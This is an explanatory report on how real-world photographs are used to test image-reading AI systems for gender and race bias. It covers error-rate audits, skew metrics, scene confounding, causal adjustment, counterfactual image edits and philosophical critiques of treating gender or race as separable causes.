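# The limits of real-world photographs for testing the fairness of AI systems

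## How photographs are used to test AI systems for bias

Researchers test image-reading AI systems for bias by running them on photographs of people from different groups and comparing the results. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. Many countries also prohibit discrimination by religion, disability, national origin or marital status. AI research has concentrated on gender and race, as Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, partly because of well-publicised failures such as an image tagger that labelled Black people as gorillas. To compare models, researchers assemble a fairness benchmark, a fixed set of images, labels and questions on which anyone can run a model.

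Testers choose what to compare based on what the system does. A program that classifies faces gives answers that are right or wrong, so they compare its error rates across groups. Newer models also answer open questions about a person or search a collection for pictures that match a description. These tasks often have no correct answer, in which case testers instead compare how often each group receives a given answer or appears in the search results.

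### Error rates and the Gender Shades study

Comparing error rates rests on a standard that Lee and colleagues set out under the name equality of odds. With Y for the correct answer, Ŷ for the system's answer and Z for the group, it requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Among cases that share the same correct answer, the system should give a positive output equally often in both groups. A pedestrian detector meets this standard for skin colour if it has the same detection rate and the same false alarm rate for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians.

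*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled a face as male or female, and much later work follows its example. None of the three companies published accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks. The benchmarks of the time would have revealed little anyway, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, two widely used collections. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, so a system could fail on most of them and lose very little of its overall score.

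Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held a large share of the seats, and because people in the African and Nordic countries tend towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. The portraits were also easy test images because the sitters cooperated, held a fairly fixed pose, and smiled or kept a neutral expression.

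The labels recorded skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The annotators labeled gender based on name, title and appearance. Combining the skin and gender labels gave four groups, each with between 21% and 31% of the people. In April and May 2017, each service misclassified the following percentages of faces:

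| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company might have quoted figures like those in the right-hand column, but they don't show how accuracy differed between groups. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would still have understated the problem. Face++, for example, did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but got a third of the darker-skinned women wrong.

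Buolamwini and Gebru recognised that differences in image quality might have produced the gap in error rates, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. They therefore repeated the comparison using only the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and a wide spread of skin types. Error rates in this group ranged from 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and from 0% to 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. This is good evidence that image quality does not fully explain the gap, but it does not show that skin colour is the cause, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that it was. They suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

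*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of two recent image generators, reports that the companies updated their services after the release of *Gender Shades* and substantially reduced the gaps, above all for darker-skinned women. It also cites a large evaluation of face recognition by the US standards agency NIST, which in 2019 found false-positive rates that differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. The 2017 figures are now out of date, and the portraits have lost some of their value as a test. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns that companies may in effect have trained later products on the portraits, because the images were available and the audit was famous. The audit's lasting contribution was its method of reporting results separately for each group and each combination of groups.

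### Neutral questions

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. Some VLMs, such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, are generative, meaning they take a picture and a written question and write an answer. Testers can therefore ask a question that the picture does not answer, such as "Can this person become a teacher?", and see whether the model's answers differ between pictures of men and pictures of women.

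Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, ran a large test of this kind on 22 openly available models, using 5,000 photographs and questions about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations. They chose traits and skills that cannot be judged from a photograph, such as greed or the ability to work under pressure. Each model had to choose between "yes", "no" and "unsure". For each question, they compared the average probability of "yes" for images of men and images of women, and counted a difference as bias if a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.001. Every model showed bias on more than 65% of the personality traits, with traits such as "moody" and "arrogant" attributed more often to men. The models also seldom chose "unsure", which Girrbach and colleagues consider a separate fault because the photographs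 give no basis for a definite answer.

No error rate exists for such questions, so the test needs a different standard. The one it relies on, at least implicitly, is demographic parity, which drops the correct answer from the earlier equation:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

One standard of fairness is that both groups should receive "yes" equally often. Lee and colleagues note that this is a poor standard where the correct answer varies with the group. Neutral questions are meant to avoid this problem. For example, if nothing in the pictures bears on who could become a teacher, men and women should receive "yes" equally often. But a photograph may show someone at work or in uniform, which could bear on the answer. Girrbach and colleagues therefore used a separate model to find images with a recognisable job and removed them before testing.

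Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, express the comparison as a single number, YGap:

YGap = (share of "yes" answers on images of men) − (share of "yes" answers on images of women).

Suppose a benchmark holds 200 photographs of men and 200 of women, and a model answers "yes" to the teacher question for 90 of the men and 110 of the women. The shares of "yes" answers are 0.45 for men and 0.55 for women, so YGap is −0.10. A positive value means the model answers "yes" more often for men, a negative value means it does so more often for women, and zero means no difference.

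Measured gaps are usually much smaller than in this example. On photographs from the COCO collection, Hirota and colleagues obtained −0.037 for one version of LLaVA and +0.028 for one version of Qwen2-VL, so the two models leaned in opposite directions on the same pictures. The sign alone does not show whether a model's answers flatter men, because more "yes" answers for men are flattering if the question is about honesty and unflattering if it is about selfishness. A score that pools many questions can also be near zero because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

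### Retrieval

CLIP is a family of vision-language models that compare images with text instead of writing answers. A CLIP model converts each image and each text into a long list of numbers, which represents a point in a shared space, and measures how close an image is to a text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows. Given the text "a photo of a doctor", the model can rank every picture in a collection from nearest to farthest. Testers take the top-ranked images, often the first 1,000, and count how many show each demographic group.

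The usual score for such a count comes from recruitment. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) introduced a measure called skew to check whether LinkedIn's searches for job candidates showed men and women in suitable proportions. A group's skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the top k results to its desired share. It is zero when the two shares are equal, positive when the group has more than its desired share and negative when it has less. MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group.

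The formula leaves open what share a group ought to have. For a job search, Geyik and colleagues could take the mix among qualified candidates as the target. A pile of photographs contains no qualified candidates for "doctor", so image testers generally take an even split:

MaxSkew@k = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(group's share of the top k ÷ (1 / number of groups)).

If 70 of the top 100 images show men and 30 show women, the skew for men is ln(0.70 / 0.50), about 0.34, and the skew for women is ln(0.30 / 0.50), about −0.51. MaxSkew@100 is the larger of the two, 0.34. It does not show which group is overrepresented. Its maximum rises with the number of groups, from ln 2 (about 0.69) for two groups to ln 7 (about 1.95) for seven, so scores for gender and race are not directly comparable.

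The texts are meant to be neutral, like the questions put to generative models. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) used ten texts of the form "a photo of a [concept] person", with concepts such as "evil" and "smart". Hirota and colleagues used 85 adjectives and 97 occupations. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) report in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* that the images CLIP ranked highest for "A photo of a smart person" were heavily skewed towards men.

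Averaged over many texts, the model's gender MaxSkew@1000 before any correction was 0.233 on the FairFace collection of faces and 0.034 on the UTKFace collection. Measured against an even split, 0.233 would mean that the favoured gender filled about 63% of the top 1,000 places, and 0.034 would mean about 52%. The model was the same both times, and only the photographs differed. Part of such a difference can be due to arithmetic, because the top 1,000 photographs from a small collection include much of that collection, which pulls their gender mix towards that of the whole collection.

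### The photographs

The same few collections recur throughout this research. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a large set of captioned photographs. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) collected gender and skin colour labels for 28,315 of the people in it. Open Images contains about nine million photographs. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) had annotators draw a box around each person in part of the collection and record each person's gender presentation and age range. The resulting dataset, MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), covers 100,000 images, according to Google's *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations* (2021).

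PHASE adds labels for gender, ethnicity, emotion and activity to pictures from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with accompanying text. FACET, a fairness benchmark, uses part of Segment Anything 1 Billion, a very large image set, and labels the people in it for attributes including gender, age and hair colour.

The remaining collections show faces with little or no surrounding scene. FairFace has labels for gender, race and age. UTKFace also has labels for gender and age, and CelebA contains pictures of celebrities labeled for many visible attributes. Schumann and colleagues point out that the labels in all three were first used to train programs that guess a person's attributes, and that researchers later found them useful for studying bias.

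The gender labels in COCO and MIAP are perceived labels, which means that an onlooker judged each person's gender from the image. A label is called self-reported if it comes from the person in the picture.

### Observational and experimental tests

Image generators are models that produce pictures, and many current ones work from a written description. These include Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, the two in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. StyleGAN2, an older face generator, turns a list of numbers into a portrait of someone who does not exist. Shifting those numbers in a suitable direction changes mainly one feature of the face, such as hair length or skin tone.

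With generators, investigators can run experimental tests rather than only observational ones. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) borrows this distinction from medicine and the social sciences. In an observational test, the investigator compares groups in existing images without controlling what else differs between them. *Gender Shades* and the question and retrieval tests described above are observational. In an experimental test, the investigator changes a chosen attribute and holds the others fixed as far as possible.

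For the teacher question, an observational test would collect photographs of men and of women and compare how often the model answers "yes" for each group. An experimental test would start with one picture of a man in a classroom, produce a second in which a woman stands in the same place in the same clothes, and ask the model the question about each picture. Images made to differ only in a chosen attribute of the person are called counterfactual images.

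Balakrishnan and colleagues prefer experiments because they think bias tests are meant to answer questions about causes. One question is whether changing only the protected attribute would change the output, as when two job applicants differ only in gender. The other is how to fix the system. An engineer who sees a high error rate for darker-skinned women needs to know whether adding more pictures of them to the training data would lower it. When Balakrishnan and colleagues re-examined the parliamentarian study with generated faces, they came to a different view of the causes. They still accept that observational tests usefully measure how unequally a system performs on the particular population in the photographs.

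## Why a gap between groups of photographs need not be caused by the group

A model that answers "yes" more often for photographs of women than for photographs of men may be responding to gender, or to something else in the pictures, such as a stove or a football, if the women and men tend to appear in different places. Comparing the average for each group cannot separate these explanations.

### How scenes get into the score

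Hirota and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. G is the gender of the person in the image, B is everything else in the image that may go along with gender, such as objects, background and colour, and O is the model's output. An arrow from G to O represents a response to gender itself, which testers usually hope to measure. Arrows from G to B and from B to O represent an indirect effect, in which women and men appear in different scenes and the model responds to the scenes. B is then a confounder, meaning that it differs between the groups and also affects the output. Parts of the image that play this role are called spurious features.

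The arrow from G to B represents a correlation, since being a woman does not directly cause anyone to be in a kitchen. The correlation may come from how people live, what photographers choose to shoot or how someone assembled the collection. Its origin does not affect the size of the gap, but it does affect whether a tester should try to remove the correlation.

The same idea can be written as a formula:

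p(o | g) = ∫ p(o | g, b) p(b | g) db

The term on the left is the probability of output o among all images of group g, which is the figure a tester reports. On the right, p(o | g, b) is the probability of that output for a person of group g in scene b, so it describes how the model behaves. The last term, p(b | g), is how common scene b is among the images of group g. It depends only on the photographs, so it would be the same for any model. The integral multiplies the two terms for each scene and adds up the results. With only a few kinds of scene, this is an ordinary weighted average.

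Suppose a collection holds only kitchen and sports photographs, and a model labels 80% of the people in kitchen photographs and 40% of the people in sports photographs "caring", regardless of gender. If 70% of the women and 30% of the men are in kitchens, the model labels 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 68% of the women caring, but only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 52% of the men. YGap, the men's share of "yes" answers minus the women's, is −0.16. A tester would report a clear bias towards women, but swapping a woman for a man in any of these pictures would not change the model's answers.

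A model can also treat men and women differently without producing a gap. A second hypothetical model adds 16 percentage points for men in every scene, so it labels 96% of the men in kitchens and 56% of the men in sports photographs as caring. Overall, it labels 68% of men as caring, the same as for women, so YGap is zero.

| "Caring" answers (%) | Women, kitchen | Men, kitchen | Women, sports | Men, sports | All women | All men |
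|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores gender | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| Model that adds 16 points for men | 80 | 96 | 40 | 56 | 68 | 68 |

With m for men and w for women, some rearranging splits any gap into two parts:

p(o | m) − p(o | w) = ∫ [p(o | m, b) − p(o | w, b)] p(b | m) db + ∫ p(o | w, b) [p(b | m) − p(b | w)] db

The first integral compares men and women in the same scene, and the second compares the scenes themselves. They are 0 and −0.16 for the model that ignores gender, and +0.16 and −0.16 for the model that favours men. An overall score gives only their sum, which is −0.16 for the model that ignores gender and 0 for the model that favours men.

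Hirota and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if scenes are unrelated to gender. In that case p(b | g) equals p(b), both groups have the same mix of scenes, and any gap must come from how the model treats men and women in the same kinds of scene. This condition is hard to meet, because B has to include everything in the image that the model might respond to.

### Equal numbers do not give equal scenes

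Many benchmarks are advertised as containing equal numbers of men and women, but the gap in the kitchen example did not depend on those numbers. A collection with 1,000 women and 1,000 men would give 68% and 52%. A collection with 1,000 women and 100 men would give the same result, with more random error in the men's figure. Hirota and colleagues balanced the genders in four benchmarks and could still predict gender from the detected objects alone much better than by guessing.

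To remove the gap, a tester would have to balance scenes within each gender. Starting from photographs of 100 women and 100 men, the tester could keep 30 kitchen and 30 sports photographs of each gender. The model that ignores gender then labels 60% of both groups as caring. This balancing discards 80 of the 200 photographs, and real images differ in far more ways than gender and scene.

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found the same weakness in collections for testing face recognition programs, which check whether two photographs show the same person. The programs' similarity scores hardly changed across samples of 200 people with 15 images each, 100 people with 20 and 50 people with 25. Pose, brightness and image quality do affect the scores, but the collections that others had offered as balanced did not control for these factors.

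Wu and Bowyer then also balanced the amount of visible face, which tends to be larger for men. For pairs of images of the same person, the gap between men's and women's scores shrank by 24% on average, and by 45% for Asian faces. For pairs showing two different people, it shrank by 27% for Black faces but grew by 88% for White faces and 152% for Indian faces, although both gaps had been small before. When they also removed men with facial hair, the same-person gap rose well above its original level for Black and Indian faces. Part of the original gap was therefore associated with visible face area. But balancing one feature changes which photographs remain, and those may differ in some other way, so a smaller gap after balancing is not necessarily more accurate.

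### Matching and regression

Statisticians have standard methods for comparisons of this kind. What they usually want to estimate is the average treatment effect, which is the average change in an outcome when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. For image i, let Yᵢ(1) be the model's output if the person shown is a woman and Yᵢ(0) the output if the person is a man in an otherwise identical picture. The average treatment effect is

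E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

where E means the average over all images. Only one of the two outputs is ever available for a natural photograph. In medicine, the corresponding difficulty is that a doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. An AI tester can run the model as often as necessary, but has no second picture to run it on.

Matching looks for a substitute. For each photograph of a woman, the tester finds a photograph of a man that is as similar as possible in other respects, and compares the model's outputs on the two. Regression adjustment keeps all the photographs and fits an equation instead. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the simplest version, for a classifier's error eᵢ on image i:

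eᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ + εᵢ

Each xᵢⱼ is 1 if image i has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and εᵢ is noise. The coefficient βⱼ is the estimated change in the error when attribute j is present and the other listed attributes stay the same. This requires the effects to be roughly additive. When the error must lie between 0 and 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues use logistic regression, in which the coefficients describe changes in the log odds of an error.

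Both methods try to replace p(b | g) in the earlier formula with p(b), a single mix of scenes for everyone. If half of all the photographs show kitchens, the adjusted figure for the model that ignores gender is 60% for both women and men. For the model that favours men, it is 60% for women and 76% for men. The adjustment gives the right answer in both cases because the example meets three conditions that real photographs often do not meet.

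One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounder. Suppose the women photographed in kitchens are often standing beside children, while the men are often wearing chef's whites. Comparing only kitchen photographs would then leave a difference that could easily affect who looks "caring". A tester can label children and chef's whites too, but can't label everything an image might contain. Balakrishnan and colleagues found after labelling their images that their image generator tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. They had no label for earrings, so a regression on their labels could not adjust for earrings.

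Another condition is overlap, meaning that both groups must appear in each kind of scene. If a collection contains no women playing ice hockey, it gives no information about how the model treats them. Matching has to drop the ice hockey pictures, while regression still produces an estimate by assuming that the difference between men and women in other scenes also holds in ice hockey scenes. In the parliamentary portraits from the *Gender Shades* audit, Balakrishnan and colleagues found very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of gender, skin colour and hair length.

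Singh, Balakrishnan and Perona (2021), in *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding*, applied matching to 30,000 photographs of celebrities. Comparing faces by raw pixels works poorly, so they ran the image generator StyleGAN2 in reverse to find, for each photograph, a list of numbers that would produce nearly the same face. They then paired men and women whose lists were similar. This balanced characteristics such as age and race between the two groups, even though the method had no labels for them. Several face recognition programs still did worse on the faces labeled female. This is evidence that the balanced characteristics do not account for the whole gender gap, at least in those programs.

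Singh and colleagues also tried matching on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a photograph belongs to one group given its other features. They fitted a model that predicted perceived gender from the StyleGAN2 numbers, paired photographs of men and women whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and discarded any photograph left without a partner. The model was right about 98% of the time, which they take as a sign that the scores are accurate. It also means that most photographs had few plausible partners. Some of the accuracy was unavoidable, because the numbers describe the whole face, including the features by which people recognise gender. Pairing men and women with nearly equal scores therefore tends to select unusual faces, whose gender is harder to recognise.

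### Adjusting for too much

The remaining condition is that the tester must not adjust for consequences of the attribute under study. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that including such a consequence in the regression can "explain away" the attribute's effect. For example, a test of whether a model treats old people differently should not compare old and young people with equally wrinkled faces, because little of what makes someone look old would be left to compare.

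The rule depends on which effect the tester wants to measure. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. In the usual causal graph, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, so comparing applicants to the same department removes part of the total effect of sex. That comparison is still right for someone who wants to measure the direct effect, to learn whether departments treated equal applications equally. In principle, one could find the direct effect by having everyone apply to the mathematics department and then changing only the applicant's sex.

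Bias tests on photographs usually aim to measure a direct effect, such as that of gender, so it makes sense to hold the setting fixed, whether it is a kitchen or a sports field. But the tester should not hold fixed every feature by which a viewer can tell a woman from a man. It is less clear whether to adjust for hair length, makeup and clothing. Without the adjustment, the tester may mistake a response to long hair for a response to gender, but adjusting may remove part of the response to gender.

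More data cannot settle which measure of bias is suitable. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, note that the same dataset is always compatible with opposing causal graphs, and that a measure may be suitable under one graph and unsuitable under another. They call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Any measure of bias assumes some causal structure and an ethical judgement about which routes from the attribute to the output are acceptable. In one of their medical examples, how common a disease is varies by race because access to healthcare is unequal, and they count this as an unfair route. In other cases, a disease may be more common in one group for physiological reasons, and a good diagnostic model should take that into account.

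### Two questions about fairness

A tester may want to know whether the model responds to the protected attribute when all else is equal. The model that ignores gender passes that test, and the model that favours men fails it. A tester may instead want to know whether groups fare differently in the images the model is used on. If those images have the same mix of kitchens and sports fields as the example, the model that ignores gender fails, because it calls women caring 16 points more often than men, and the model that favours men passes, because it treats the two groups equally on average.

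Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, find a similar division in research on medical images. Some researchers want the best possible results for each group on data like the training data, while others want a model that would do well on data without the bias. Researchers often do not specify which goal they have. This matters in practice because a common remedy is to train a model so that its internal description of an image holds no information about the group. Jones and colleagues proved that if test data have the same distribution as training data, this remedy cannot remove information the model would otherwise have used without reducing its ability to predict.

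The strongest defence of natural photographs is that they help test how a system treats people in actual use. People who upload pictures to a service upload the whole picture, including the background. If a recruitment tool marks down applicants for a type of background that is common in one group's homes, members of that group lose jobs even though the tool never responded to their ethnicity. A test that held the background fixed would hide this harm, so on this view the correlation between group and scene is part of what a test ought to measure. Hirota and colleagues, who are critical of current benchmarks, accept that real photographs reflect actual use better than synthetic ones and avoid the biases of image generators.

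The defence holds only if the test photographs have the same mix of scenes as the images in use. Suppose the model that ignores gender moves to a service where 90% of the women and 10% of the men are in kitchens. It now labels 76% of the women and 44% of the men as caring, and the gap has doubled to 32 points. On a service where women and men appear in the same mix of scenes, the gap is zero. Few benchmarks come from the service where the model is meant to be used. Balakrishnan and colleagues observe that the middle-aged African and Scandinavian politicians in *Gender Shades* do not represent, for example, Black and White Americans in general.

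Results for each group in each scene, p(o | g, b), can be combined with the mix of scenes on a particular service to predict the gap there, which a single score does not allow. Balakrishnan and colleagues make a similar argument for experimental tests, which estimate the effect of each attribute separately and so can help predict unequal outcomes in different populations. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the list of scenes, and natural photographs from the service are still needed to estimate how common each scene is.

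### Fair on pairs, unfair between groups

For data in tables, such as loan records, there is some support for the idea that a model that passes one kind of test also passes the other. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that if a rule would treat each person the same if their protected attribute were different, it also gives positive results equally often to each group. Anthis and Veitch, in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023), worked out causal conditions under which the two kinds of fairness correspond.

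Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the idea on images. They used an image editor called InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two collections of faces, CelebA and LFW. This gave 720 pairs of original and edited photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five people checked each pair against guidelines covering features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline, and the researchers kept only the pairs that at least three of the five accepted. This left 230 pairs from CelebA and 144 from LFW, in collections named CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five other people then judged that the editor had changed sex correctly in 97% and 99% of these, and had preserved hair colour and smiling in about 96% and 94%.

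The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual disparity, the percentage of pairs on which a classifier changes its answer when the person's apparent sex changes. They also measured each classifier's departure from equality of odds on the original photographs, as the largest difference between men and women in percentage points. They compared ordinary training with counterfactual pairing, which penalises a classifier for representing the two images of a pair differently.

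| Training method | CelebA: answers that change within pairs (%) | CelebA: gap between groups | LFW: answers that change within pairs (%) | LFW: gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

Pairing made the classifiers much more consistent when only sex changed, but the gap between groups grew slightly in both collections. On CelebA, the gap was very large both before and after pairing.

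Jung and colleagues attribute the gap to a third attribute that correlates with sex but is not caused by the features that the editor changes. Their main example is hair length. Both images in a pair have hair of the same length, so pairing does not stop a classifier from using it. Men and women in the original photographs do differ in hair length, so a classifier that relies on it will treat them differently. Jung and colleagues proved that if a classifier is perfectly consistent on pairs, its sensitivity to the third attribute sets an upper limit on the gap between groups. A sensitive classifier may therefore have a large gap, but the theorem does not show that it must.

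To check the explanation, they edited the hair length in CelebA photographs. This changed the classifiers' answers 15% of the time after ordinary training and 20% of the time after counterfactual pairing. A classifier that can no longer use sex as a shortcut seems to rely more on hair. They then trained a classifier to keep its output close to an ordinary classifier's average output for the two images in each pair. Its answers changed with hair length only 11% of the time, and the gap between groups fell to 13 points, but accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 93.1%.

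Methods designed to equalise results between groups did not reliably stop answers from changing within pairs. One of them cut the gap between groups on LFW from 7.66 to 2.15, but answers still changed in 16% of the pairs, compared with 18% under ordinary training. On CelebA the same method improved both measures. The pairs are few and cover only sex and two simple tasks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other models. The study still shows convincingly that success on pairs does not guarantee equal results between groups.

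### Can gender or race change alone?

So far, this report has assumed that gender and the scene are separate things. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption is mistaken. Their criticism extends beyond image testing to audit studies, in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that calling an act discriminatory both describes and judges it. Finding that race caused an outcome is therefore not enough to detect discrimination, because doing so also requires an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment.

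Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct the argument at causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. In the Berkeley graph, this implies that an applicant's sex exists apart from its effects on department choice and admission. They reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If sex were only a bodily feature, like having size 8 feet, treating people differently because of it would be irrational or mean, but it would not be the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination.

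In the earlier example, the objection is that the kitchen is more than a confounder to control for, because the association between women and domestic care is part of the social meaning of being a woman. A model that links kitchens with caring may be reproducing that association. Edited images have a related problem, because putting a woman's face above the same apron can change what the apron suggests about its wearer, even though the apron's pixels stay the same.

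Greiner and Rubin replied in 2011 that the relevant cause is the perception of race. An investigator can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race, though not the race itself. This reply fits image testing well, since Balakrishnan and colleagues define the gender of a generated face as the gender that onlookers report.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman waving a stick and muttering, in one version with a pointed hat and warts, and in the other with a flat hat and clear skin. The anthropologist may think she has changed only whether people perceive the woman as a witch. But her subjects see a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself in the second, so the perceived action has changed too. Hu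 and Kohler-Hausmann also cite experiments in which people were more likely to categorise the same sort of individual as White in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. If clothing helps to determine perceived race, a tester who holds clothing fixed may also be holding part of perceived race fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible, but they want researchers to state openly what they count as part of race, and why they think the remaining comparison is one of fair and unfair treatment.

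Other replies break the attribute into parts. Sen and Wasow proposed in 2016 that race has several constituents, any of which an investigator might vary, and Weinberger proposed in 2022 that the signals of race are what matter. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, find neither reply adequate and instead compare race to a colour. If a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, one can correctly say that it pecked because the object was red, or because it was crimson. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade, so red and crimson belong in two separate causal models, one coarser than the other, but redness is still a cause. In the same way, race can be a cause even though changing it always means changing some of the appearances, ancestry and social relations that make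 it up.

This works neatly if every way of making the coarse change has the same effect. The bird, for example, must peck at scarlet as readily as at crimson. Mossé and colleagues call this requirement causal consistency and allow it to hold approximately. To check it with photographs, a tester could edit a picture of a man to show a woman in several ways, such as with long or short hair and with or without makeup, and see whether the model's answers shift by about the same amount each time. If they do, it is reasonable to speak of an effect of perceived gender. Otherwise, the result applies only to a particular set of edits. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still decide which features make up the category, and that people with different views may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

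*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals. These keep the causal laws fixed and trace what else would have had to be different if an attribute were different, rather than changing that attribute alone. For a photograph of a man in a workshop, the comparison might be a woman in whatever setting would have been likely for her. This preserves the link between gender and setting, but it also brings back the differences in scene that counterfactual images are meant to remove.

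Edited images are still useful despite this objection. A tester can establish whether a model's answer changes after a specified edit without a theory of gender, but needs one to call the change an effect of gender. Jung and colleagues had to make this decision about makeup, which their image editor tended to remove when it changed women into men. They did not consider makeup a sex characteristic, but they told their checkers to accept differences in makeup so that they would not lose pairs for that reason alone. A classifier that responds to makeup can therefore appear in their results to respond to sex, although one that responds to hair length does not.

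## What goes along with gender and race in widely used photographs

Scenes can distort a bias score only if women and men, or people of different races, tend to appear in different scenes. Researchers can check this from the photographs and their labels, without running the models being tested. Such audits have found differences in what people are doing, the objects around them, how the photographer framed them and even the average colour of the picture.

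### Activities and objects

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, counted men and women by activity in imSitu, a collection of web images in which each picture carries a verb, such as "cooking", and a record of who is performing it. They kept 212 verbs that describe human activities, which left about 60,000 images, and worked out for each verb

men's share = images of men ÷ (images of men + images of women).

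Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training images, so women outnumbered them two to one, although the paper's abstract describes cooking as "over 33% more likely" to involve women. Images of shopping, microwaving and washing also showed more women than men, while images of driving, shooting and coaching showed more men. For nearly half of the verbs, one gender accounted for at least 70% of the images.

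COCO had no gender labels, so the same audit inferred them from the captions. An image counted as showing a man if any caption used "man" and none used "woman", and as showing a woman in the reverse case. Of the 66 kinds of object that appeared often enough with people to be included, 86.6% appeared more often with men. These included tennis rackets, snowboards and boats, while knives, forks and spoons appeared more often with women.

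Many COCO objects appear more often with men simply because the collection has more pictures of men. Using labels made in the same way, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, counted 16,225 training images of men and 6,601 of women, so an object unrelated to gender would have a men's share of about 71%. An object with a men's share of 65% appears more often with men in total, but is about three-quarters as common in pictures of men as in pictures of women. Adjusting for the overall numbers can also make a difference larger. Men appear in 58% of the imSitu images that Wang and colleagues used, and after adjusting for this, cooking is nearly three times as common in pictures of women as in pictures of men. These adjusted comparisons are the relevant ones for a bias score, which compares an average over pictures of women with an average over pictures of men.

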